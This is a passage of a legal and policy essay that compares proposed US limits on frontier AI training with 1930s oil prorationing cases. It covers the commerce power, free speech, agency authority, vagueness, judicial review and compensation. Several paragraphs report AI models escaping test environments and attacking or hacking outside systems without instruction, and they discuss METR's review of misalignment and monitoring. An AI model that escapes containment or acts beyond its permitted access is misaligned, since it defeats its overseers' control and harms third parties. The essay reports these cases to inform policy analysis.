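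People usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, but the bill's summary also applies the term to any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale as well as the future machines its sponsors describe.

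Sanders had also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, as S. 4214. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, but developers could still train models in the ones they already have. The moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects and expressly lifted it. The list includes government review of AI products before release, but also job losses, electricity bills, climate change and union labor.

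| Bill | What it would stop | What would trigger it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Development, deployment or internal use of a named model | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | After 45 days if provisional; after 90 days, renewable, if final |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of a system, or access to it | A covered incident that has already happened | No date set |
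| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence for good; advanced development for a time | Passage of the bill | For the pause, when a new agency has rules and a review process |
| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Passage of the bill | When Congress passes the listed laws and lifts it |

### Champlin's argument restated

In *Champlin*, Justice Butler upheld a limit on a company that wasted nothing itself, because its full production would damage the pool and push its neighbours into wasteful production. With AI training in place of oil production, the argument would run roughly like this:

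1. Training a frontier model can gravely harm people outside the company.
2. A developer cannot solve the problem by holding back alone, because its rivals will keep going.
3. A limit on training is reasonably calculated to reduce the harm.
4. Any effect on prices is incidental.

### Harm to people outside the company

The first premise needs less legal support for AI than it did for oil. In *Ohio Oil*, the Supreme Court had to explain why the owners' shared position above a pool gave the state something to protect, but a state needs no such explanation to protect life. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Court upheld a fine on a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination, and the state did not have to show that he shared property with the people he might infect.

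But the danger can justify a limit on training only if it comes from training. Pumping oil directly lowered the pressure in the pool. Training produces a model, which is a set of numbers on a company's computers, and most of the disasters in the FRONTIER Act's definition would happen later, when someone used the model. If the worry is that customers will ask a finished model for help with a biological weapon, a ban on releasing the model might be enough.

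A model can do harm before release in at least three ways. It can act outside its test environment, as OpenAI's unreleased model did in July. A thief can copy it. Its developer can also use it inside the company, where it might do damage. The case for stopping training is strongest where training itself gives the model a chance to act on the outside world, or where the finished model would be too dangerous to keep even in a secure facility.

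The legal basis for a limit also depends on which government imposes it. Oklahoma used its police power, but Congress has no general police power. Even to protect life, Congress must rely on a power listed in the Constitution, most obviously its power over commerce between the states and with other countries. The FRONTIER Act is plainly written with this requirement in mind, since several of its definitions include the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce".

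In 1932 that might not have been enough, since Butler treated oil production as a local activity. Courts now read the commerce power much more broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. The power still has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, for a product sold nationwide, is much closer to ordinary commerce than either activity.

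A state could still use its police power directly. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That list does not include a plain cap on training, though it probably covers a rule requiring developers to get outside approval before training.

### Whether one developer can hold back

S. 4214 offers some support for the second premise. Its findings cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. Oil operators at Seminole were in a similar position in 1927. However, a chief executive gives up nothing by saying he would stop if everyone else did.

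In one respect, the pressure to race is also weaker in AI than it was in oil. An owner who shut down an oil well could lose oil to the neighbours for good, while an AI developer that stops training keeps its models, data and chips, and mainly loses time. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. So a developer can withstand stopping alone for eleven days, but this is little evidence of whether it could stop for a year, when customers and investors would have time to leave.

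Section 8 fits this premise badly. Oklahoma's limits held every producer to the same proportion. A section 8 order would stop one named model while rival companies continued, and might even sped up to win its developer's customers. The Sanders-Casar pause is closer to prorationing because it would stop every advanced developer at once. But an order against one model can be based on evidence about that model, while a general pause requires assuming that all the models share the danger.

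Neither measure could bind developers in other countries. Oklahoma's oil limits could not bind East Texas in 1931 either, but they could still save gas pressure and oil in Oklahoma. A dangerous model trained in China, however, could harm people in the United States, so foreign competition weakens both the safety case and the commercial case for an American limit.

Trump made this objection more bluntly when he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, and S. 4214 would ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. These provisions help answer the objection, but an American court could not assume that other countries would adopt similar limits.

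If American companies are training the most capable models, stopping them may still reduce the largest risk until others catch up, even if nobody else stops. The further ahead the United States is, the more an American limit could achieve alone, and Trump said the country was ahead of China "by a lot".

Commissioner Sitton's 2020 draft order looked like a measure to support oil prices because it depended on production cuts elsewhere. The same inference would mislead a judge in a case about AI training. A training limit that depended on limits elsewhere could well be a sincere safety measure, since everyone's training may add to the danger.

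### Whether the limit would reduce the harm

Section 8 does well on the third premise when the danger has a specific cause that the developer can fix. An order must describe the circumstances that create the risk, what would end the order, and any corrective action that would make the work safe enough to continue. It can restrict only part of a developer's work. If a model repeatedly gains access to the internet during training, the Secretary could forbid a live connection and let the run otherwise continue. OpenAI already does its frontier training without live internet access.

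The Secretary must also rescind the order once the work would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Similarly, an oil cap aimed only at preventing waste would have risen as storage was added.

The compute threshold is a rougher tool because it determines which models the Secretary can reach by the size of the training run, not by how dangerous the resulting model is. The bill would let officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though it requires them to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method could produce an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, or 10²⁵ operations, that model would fall outside section 8 unless it derived from one already under an order.

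The two Sanders bills are harder to match to a particular harm. A general pause would stop new training runs from producing more dangerous models, just as shutting every well in Texas would have prevented some physical waste. But it would apply to every developer, however good its containment, and would end when an agency finished its rules, whether or not any particular model had become safer.

The data center moratorium is even less direct. It would slow the growth in computing power available for training, but developers with large existing data centers would keep using them. It could also remain in force after every safety problem had been solved if Congress had not yet dealt with electricity bills.

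In *Champlin*, Butler showed that full production was wasteful, but not that 6 percent was the right limit. Similarly, a finding that frontier training is dangerous would support some limit, but it would not show that the limit should start at 10²⁶ operations or last for two years. Section 8 largely avoids this problem by using the threshold only to determine which models it covers and requiring a separate finding about each one. A general pause would still have the problem, though a court would give Congress wide discretion to set the limit.

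### Price effects and mixed purposes

Since *Nebbia*, a limit has not needed the fourth premise to be constitutional. If a suspension made AI services more expensive or helped the suspended company's rivals, the government could admit this and still defend the order as a protection for the public.

The old distinction could return through the wording of the statute, as it did in Texas. The FRONTIER Act counts damage to property, but its definition of "property" excludes the value of company shares. The Kill Switch Act counts "economic damages" without defining them. If an AI trading system malfunctioned and cut the value of the stock market by $500 billion without injuring anyone, that would probably be a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, as long as the system was large enough. The fall in share prices would not count under the FRONTIER Act, much as economic waste did not count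 under Texas law before November 1932.

So a Commerce Secretary who suspended a model to save jobs or steady the markets would exceed the statute, even if the Constitution allowed the suspension. A court would have less basis for enforcing such a limit under S. 4214, because the bill's findings include both Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" and predictions about warehouse robots and white-collar work. Mixing these concerns makes it hard to say that the moratorium's ground is catastrophic risk, though it does not make the bill unconstitutional, since Congress may pursue several legitimate aims at once.

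The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also have more than one aim. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as hoping both to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and to keep the United States the global leader in AI. These aims conflict if the leading American model is the dangerous one. Section 8 resolves the conflict on paper, because the Secretary's finding concerns only the risk.

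### The evidence for a finding of risk

The analogy is weakest on evidence. By 1931 Oklahomans had seen oil go to waste, and the trial court in *Champlin* could compare what the wells could produce with what the pipelines could carry, but nobody has seen an AI model kill thousands of people. In *Julian*, Justice Riley objected to restricting a lawful business merely because waste might follow, and an AI developer would have a stronger case for the same objection.

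The best evidence from actual events is the July breach, which shows that an OpenAI model can escape its test environment and attack another company without anyone telling it to. The dangers listed in the FRONTIER Act's definition include evading control and carrying out cyberattacks without human oversight. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

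But the publicly known damage from the July breach was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. To show a catastrophic risk, the Secretary would have to explain why the next model could do far more damage, or why the same failure could happen somewhere far more dangerous, such as a power grid. Either explanation would be a forecast, though one based on a known failure.

OpenAI's September pause could help either side. The government could argue that the company itself thought the danger serious enough to stop training. OpenAI could answer that it fixed the problem in eleven days, well within the 45 days of a provisional order. It has since set its strongest models to test its containment continually, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a command. If those measures work, section 8 might require the Secretary to lift a suspension almost as soon as it began. A court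 would want to know whether anyone outside the company had checked the measures.

An outside evaluation of another developer's risk claim already exists, and it is equally awkward for the government and the company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right.

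METR's main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Both sides would quote the review, Anthropic's lawyers for its conclusion and the government's for its reasons. On the evidence from July, the review gives little support for finding that a catastrophe is imminent. It gives much more support for worrying about a later model, because limited capability protects people only until someone trains a more capable one. The review also covers only misalignment, so it leaves out the possibility that a well-behaved model could help a person build a weapon.

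The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar judgement about loss of control. It concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The report defined loss of control as people having no clear way to regain control, so the July breach does not refute its conclusion. But it assessed models from before that breach, so it would be a poor basis for a finding in 2027, whichever side relied on it.

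In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should prepare to withstand accidents and misuse instead of restricting development to prevent a takeover by superintelligence. Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent is one expert's estimate, and nobody can check it against past frequencies. A judge would have no good way to choose between his view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor.

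In most cases a judge would not have to decide which experts are right about the risk. In *Rowan & Nichols*, Frankfurter refused to choose between petroleum engineers and left the decision to the commission, and modern courts also defer to agencies on scientific forecasts. If Congress imposed a pause by statute, it would not need a record of evidence to survive rational-basis review. The Sanders-Casar pause would therefore need less proof in court than a section 8 order against a single model, even though the pause is much broader.

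Courts' deference to agency orders has limits. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court set aside a federal limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia. Four justices held that the agency first had to find a significant risk at the existing exposure level. They thought a one in a thousand chance of death might well be significant, but a one in a billion chance could not be. They did not demand scientific certainty, but they would not let the agency assume that a known poison was dangerous at every dose.

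The court decided that case on the wording of a workplace safety law, so the decision would not bind a court interpreting the FRONTIER Act. A court could still reasonably take a similar approach, because the bill requires a "material" risk. A Secretary who could show that a particular model had escaped containment in two of 50 trials, and explain what it might have reached, would have a much stronger case than one who cited a survey of experts. These hypothetical trials would not measure the probability of a catastrophe, but they would give the court evidence about the specific model, as pressure readings and pipeline counts do for an oil field.

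The developer will usually hold the best evidence. An agency would need access to the company's records to learn what a model did during training, whereas Oklahoma's umpires could measure a well's flow themselves. METR thought that examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report pointed to weaker monitoring than the public evidence suggested. A section 8 finding could therefore have stronger or weaker support than outsiders can see.

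The bill partly makes up for this by putting the burden of proof on the government at the first hearing. Champlin had to show that Oklahoma's limits were unreasonable, whereas the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported a provisional order. The developer would also get to see the information behind the order.

The testing requirement has a gap, however. Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. A Secretary who had published no such methods would not have to prepare an assessment, and could end up defending a limit in court without having made any tests, as the Texas commission did in 1931.

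## Legal objections that a training limit would face and oil limits mostly did not

An AI developer could argue that training a model is a way of expressing ideas, an argument no oil producer made in court about pumping oil. A judge who agreed would demand much better evidence than Oklahoma produced in *Champlin*. Oil producers argued about statutory authority and vague wording, sometimes successfully, and could take those arguments to court fairly quickly. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would keep most challenges out of court for the first weeks of an order.

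### Whether training is speech

The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project, and discuss it at conferences. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a federal trial court and then the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to exchange ideas. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew its 1999 opinion to rehear the case, so that opinion is not binding, and the government loosened its rules.

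In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts must consider what the code does when a computer runs it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea in it.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights, the numbers that training produces. Engineers write the algorithms in languages such as Python and discuss them with one another, whereas the weights serve as instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses trillions of them one by one. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* agrees about weights, noting that no human writes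 or can read them. This distinction favours the government because a training limit would let engineers publish an algorithm and would only stop them from running it at a certain scale.

Developers have a better precedent in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority reasoned that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the same right of editorial control covers a developer's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. However, Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that removing posts might not count as expression when an AI tool rather than a person decides what to remove.

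Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, gives a more specific example, the "constitution" on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. This document, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, describes the character and values Anthropic wants the models to have. It is probably the best case for calling training expressive, because it has a human author and an intended message. But it does not show that the First Amendment protects training however large the training run. Anthropic could teach the same values to a smaller model, and a compute cap would apply equally to a company with a different constitution or none.

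A developer could also argue that a training limit restricts the speech people would produce with the finished model. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* sets out the argument that a cap on AI computation would restrict the production of prose, images, music and video. The Supreme Court protected the materials of speech in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), when it struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But that tax singled out the press, whereas a training limit would apply regardless of how customers used the model, and people could keep writing with existing models.

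In *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), Salib argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a system such as ChatGPT produces text. Barthold replies that the public has a right to receive information regardless of its source. This dispute matters less for a ban on training than for a rule about what a chatbot may say, because a training ban stops a model before it produces any output.

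No American legislature has capped AI training, so the most recent rulings concern other issues. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI sued to block the law, but a federal judge refused in March 2026, treating the required disclosures as commercial speech and applying an intermediate level of review, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the parties began filing briefs in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The case offers little guidance on whether training itself is speech, because the law only requires companies to describe their training. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output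 was speech.

### How the answer changes the proof

The government's burden depends on how a court classifies training.

| If the court sees the limit as restricting | The government must show |
|---|---|
| Conduct with no expressive element | Any conceivable rational reason |
| Conduct, with an incidental burden on expression | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden no greater than that interest requires |
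| Expression, because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Publication, by forbidding it in advance | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

The test for incidental burdens on speech comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed draft cards to run the draft, and that need did not depend on why he burned his.

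If a court thought the First Amendment applied to a training limit at all, it would most likely use this test. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce suspends a training run because the model keeps breaking out of its test environment. The danger would be the same whatever opinions the model expressed, so the government's interest in stopping the run would be unrelated to suppressing speech. The Lawfare scholars compare safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which would be lawful even though it would stop protesters from burning effigies.

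The government would still need more evidence than under rational-basis review. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), four justices wrote that the government must show that the harms are real, not merely conjectural, and that the rule will reduce them directly and materially. Even a general pause enacted by statute would need a record of evidence. Section 8 would have an advantage because the Secretary must set out the facts about a particular model before issuing a final order.

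The government's evidence for a training limit could include forecasts. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of TikTok burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. It gave weight to the government's prediction that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, even if China had not yet done so. The case is the best recent precedent for acting before a catastrophe, but it involved an identified foreign adversary and a known collection of data, and there is less evidence for a prediction that a model will kill thousands of people.

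If the Secretary stopped a training run because the model would explain how to make a pathogen, the developer could argue that the government was objecting to the content of the model's answers. Mark and Scher think the government might meet even the stricter test for restrictions based on content. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that the groups were about to attack. They expect courts to apply that reasoning more readily to help with biological weapons than to loss of control, which may seem too abstract.

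The hardest test in the table comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright moratorium comes close to this kind of censorship, while a licensing scheme with clear standards is safer. They found one case in which a court stopped publication on comparable grounds. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

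In the hydrogen bomb case, everyone in the courtroom knew what the weapon could do, but a court would not know that about an untrained model. If judges applied the Pentagon Papers test to training, almost any general pause would fail. They probably wouldn't apply it, because a company that stops training is not holding back anything it was ready to publish. Classifying research papers, which Mark and Scher also discuss, would be a much clearer case of censorship.

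### Whether an agency could act without Congress

In *MacMillan*, Hutcheson struck down the Texas order because the legislature had not authorised it. Since then, courts have become stricter about federal agencies' claims to authority. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and to decide its meaning themselves. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must also point to clear authorisation from Congress.

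LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. It lists the Defense Production Act, the export control rules and the emergency powers act that President Trump used for tariffs among the more promising existing tools. None of them is well suited to capping domestic training.

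The U.S. Supreme Court weakened the case for using emergency powers in February 2026, when six justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that an emergency statute's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a dissent, joined by two justices, that he would not apply the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute like this one.

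So the Court did not settle how the doctrine applies to emergencies. In *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), Venable still expects the decision to influence how lower courts treat new claims of executive power. Government lawyers defending a training limit would surely call AI a matter of national security, to try to keep the dissenters and win over at least two other justices.

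Lawyers defending a training ban under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have one advantage over those who defended the tariffs. The act lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions, and a ban on training fits those words better than a tax fits "regulate". But the threat must originate largely outside the United States, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A developer's foreign investors might satisfy the property requirement, but the threat would still be domestic if the worry is that an American model will escape from an American data center.

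The government's strongest action so far relied on export controls. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on June 30.

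Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely authority for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

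Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal basis plausible but sees a gap in it. Model weights are the clearest example of an exportable technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer queries the model. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American computers. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

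Even a broad reading of export law would not support a cap on training. The June letter restricted who could access two finished models. A similar letter could disrupt a training run by barring foreign engineers from working on it, but Americans could continue the run inside the United States.

The Defense Production Act is designed to increase production. President Biden issued an order under its information-gathering title requiring developers to report on their training, and a Mercatus Center paper argues that parts of even that order went beyond the act. The act's main power of compulsion, in Title I, lets a president prioritise defence orders and allocate materials. Lawfare describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use that power against Anthropic as an enormous escalation. A president might try to allocate chips away from a dangerous training run, but would have to explain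 how this promoted national defence, and a court would probably see the allocation as a pretext for capping training. Congress has extended the act through September 2026.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its clear wording would answer most of the major questions objection. Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an export letter issued on that ground would be unenforceable. An official could try to avoid this rule by citing espionage instead. But the bill covers action taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of the catastrophic risk, so a judge would have to look for the real reason, as Hutcheson did in Texas.

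### Whether a developer can tell what is forbidden

A law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it forbids. In *Champlin*, the Court struck down a penalty for committing "waste" on this ground but left the commission's numerical limits in force. Section 8 is less vulnerable to this objection because it penalizes breaking an order, and each order must name the model, describe the dangerous practice "with reasonable particularity", list the restrictions and give a timetable. A developer ordered to disconnect a named model from the internet by a set date can comply without working out what "catastrophic risk" means.

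Section 8 is less clear about later models. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. Suppose a developer used the suspended model to write 15 percent of the training data for its successor. The developer would have to guess whether 15 percent is substantial, and would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day if it guessed wrong. Prison would be less of a worry, because it applies only to willful violations. The Secretary could avoid the problem by putting a percentage in the order.

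The ban that Sanders and Casar propose has a more serious problem if it applies to developers directly. A system can count as superintelligent under their definition if it matches people across "a broad range" of tasks. A model might surpass most people at mathematics, programming and translation, yet fail at running a small shop. Reasonable people would disagree about whether that range is broad. A developer also has to decide whether to train a model before knowing what it will be able to do.

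An agency could fix much of the vagueness by publishing tests and letting developers ask for a ruling in advance. The Supreme Court relaxed the fair-warning rule for businesses in *Hoffman Estates*, but it also said that a stricter standard applies where a law interferes with speech. A developer who won on the First Amendment question would therefore have a stronger vagueness claim as well.

Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that, without a published standard, nobody knew after the government's dispute with Anthropic what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute and opposes any system of government approval, but section 8 of the bill would answer much of this complaint, because it requires an order to state the conditions for lifting it. Developers would still have little guidance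 before an order, since the bill does not say how likely a disaster must be to justify one.

A compute threshold solves the problem of notice almost completely. For the main training run of a language model, engineers often use this estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A developer can calculate before a training run begins whether it will cross the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A standard model with 1 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) trained on 17 trillion tokens (word fragments) needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would need 0.96 × 10²⁶, just under it.

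But nobody thinks that training a model on 17 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion makes it dangerous. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines how rules based on the scale of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, could become less effective as progress comes from other sources. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by also counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not count the computing that a finished model uses when it runs, so a model below the threshold could become more capable by working on each problem for longer.

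This poor fit would survive rational-basis review. A court applying *O'Brien* would examine it more closely, especially where the limit stops large models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Section 8 avoids most of this difficulty because it requires a separate finding about each model. A flat ban above 10²⁶ operations would give clearer notice but would be harder to justify.

### Penalties and the wait for a court

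A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer can then ask for a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill, no court may review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one.

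The bill makes an exception for a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority or position under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer who argues that the Secretary misread the test results would have to wait, and so might one who argues that a particular order violates its right to free speech, because that claim does not challenge the section as a whole. A court would probably read the exception broadly, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required a very clear statement before it would read a law as barring courts from hearing constitutional claims.

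Some disputes might never reach a judge. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days and issued no final order, the bill would give courts no later opportunity to review the Secretary's facts. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, which limits abuse, but a developer wrongly suspended for six weeks could still lose its lead over its rivals.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can set it aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A developer that ignores a final order and waits for the government to sue cannot argue in that suit that the order was invalid.

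The penalties make ignoring an order very risky:

maximum civil penalty = $10 million × number of violations × days

A single violation lasting the full 45 days of a provisional order could cost $450 million. Oklahoma's commission could fine a producer at most $500 a day, or $22,500 over the same period. Anyone who willfully violates a section 8 order, or directs someone else to, also faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

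Oil producers got their hearing earlier. In *Champlin*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the finding that Oklahoma's commission had made each order after notifying everyone concerned and hearing evidence. Producers could then appeal to the state supreme court. An appeal did not automatically suspend the limits, but Champlin persuaded a federal court to stay their enforcement while the case continued, because the company would otherwise suffer irreparable loss. Under section 8, no court could stay enforcement of a provisional order on the ground that the Secretary had the facts wrong.

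The government's best reply is that an oil field loses pressure over months, which gives a commission time for a hearing, whereas a model that has learned to escape could do so overnight. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city officials destroy food they believed was rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue them afterwards if they were wrong.

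*Yakus v. United States* (1944) also helps the government. During the Second World War, Congress sent all challenges to maximum prices to a single special court, which could not suspend a price while it considered a challenge. Albert Yakus, who had sold beef above the legal price, wanted to argue at his criminal trial that the price was invalid. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, partly because he could have challenged the price in the special court. That reasoning supports section 8's rules for final orders, but it gives less support to a provisional order that no court ever reviews.

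A developer would respond by citing *Ex parte Young* (1908), which concerned Minnesota's limits on railway rates. The Supreme Court held that a state may not set penalties so high that companies are afraid to challenge a law in court. This argument is weaker against Section 8 after a final order, because a developer can obey the order while suing. It is stronger during the provisional stage, when a developer that obeys can get only an administrative hearing.

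The wait would be hardest to defend if training counted as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required prompt review by a judge and put the burden of proof on the censor. Section 8 puts the burden on the Secretary and sets short deadlines, but it sends the developer to the Secretary's own officer, which may take six weeks. Congress could remove much of this objection, with little loss of safety, by letting the Washington court hear an urgent challenge within a few days while the order stays in force.

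Even as drafted, section 8 would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commerce Department published neither its order nor its reasons, and according to Londoño, Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress set a standard of evidence for such emergency action, borrowing sanctions law's requirements for written findings and notice to Congress. Section 8 would require written findings for a final order and notice to Congress within three days of any order.

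### Whether the government would owe compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. A developer might argue that a training limit takes the value of its chips, its data and a half-trained model. Courts usually reject such claims when a rule restricts the use of property but leaves the owner in possession. In *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A section 8 suspension could last 135 days before its first renewal, and the developer could use its chips for other work in the meantime.

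A permanent ban would support a stronger takings claim, particularly if a company owned equipment with no other use. But AI chips have many uses, and in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the Court said that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless.

Courts treat taking possession of property differently from limiting its use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop under a programme meant to keep prices stable. In *Champlin*, Butler similarly upheld limits on how much oil the company could produce, but wrote that seizing a producer's wells and selling the oil deprived the owner of property without compensation. By the same reasoning, the government would probably have to pay if it ordered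 a developer to hand over a model's weights, but not if it ordered the developer to stop a training run.

Developers may also claim that an order exposes their trade secrets. xAI made a similar claim against California's disclosure law, but the judge found that it had not identified its secrets specifically enough to succeed at that stage. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary remove trade secrets from an order before publishing it, so a developer would have little basis for such a claim.

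## When a training limit would look like protection for leading AI firms

A limit on AI training can reduce a real danger and still raise the profits of the leading firms. It spares them the cost of training the next model, slows the challengers who would have caught up, and lets the leaders keep charging for the models they already sell. Firms can support such a limit in good faith and still benefit from it, just as an oil producer who sincerely wanted to save gas pressure could also expect a better price under prorationing.

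### How a limit can raise the leaders' profits

Suppose two leading developers, A and B, already sell models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a challenger, C, is about to train its first. Congress bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations but lets firms keep selling the models they have. The table compares the same year with and without the ban, using invented figures in billions of dollars.

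| Firm | Ban? | Sales | Cost of running models | Training | Profit |
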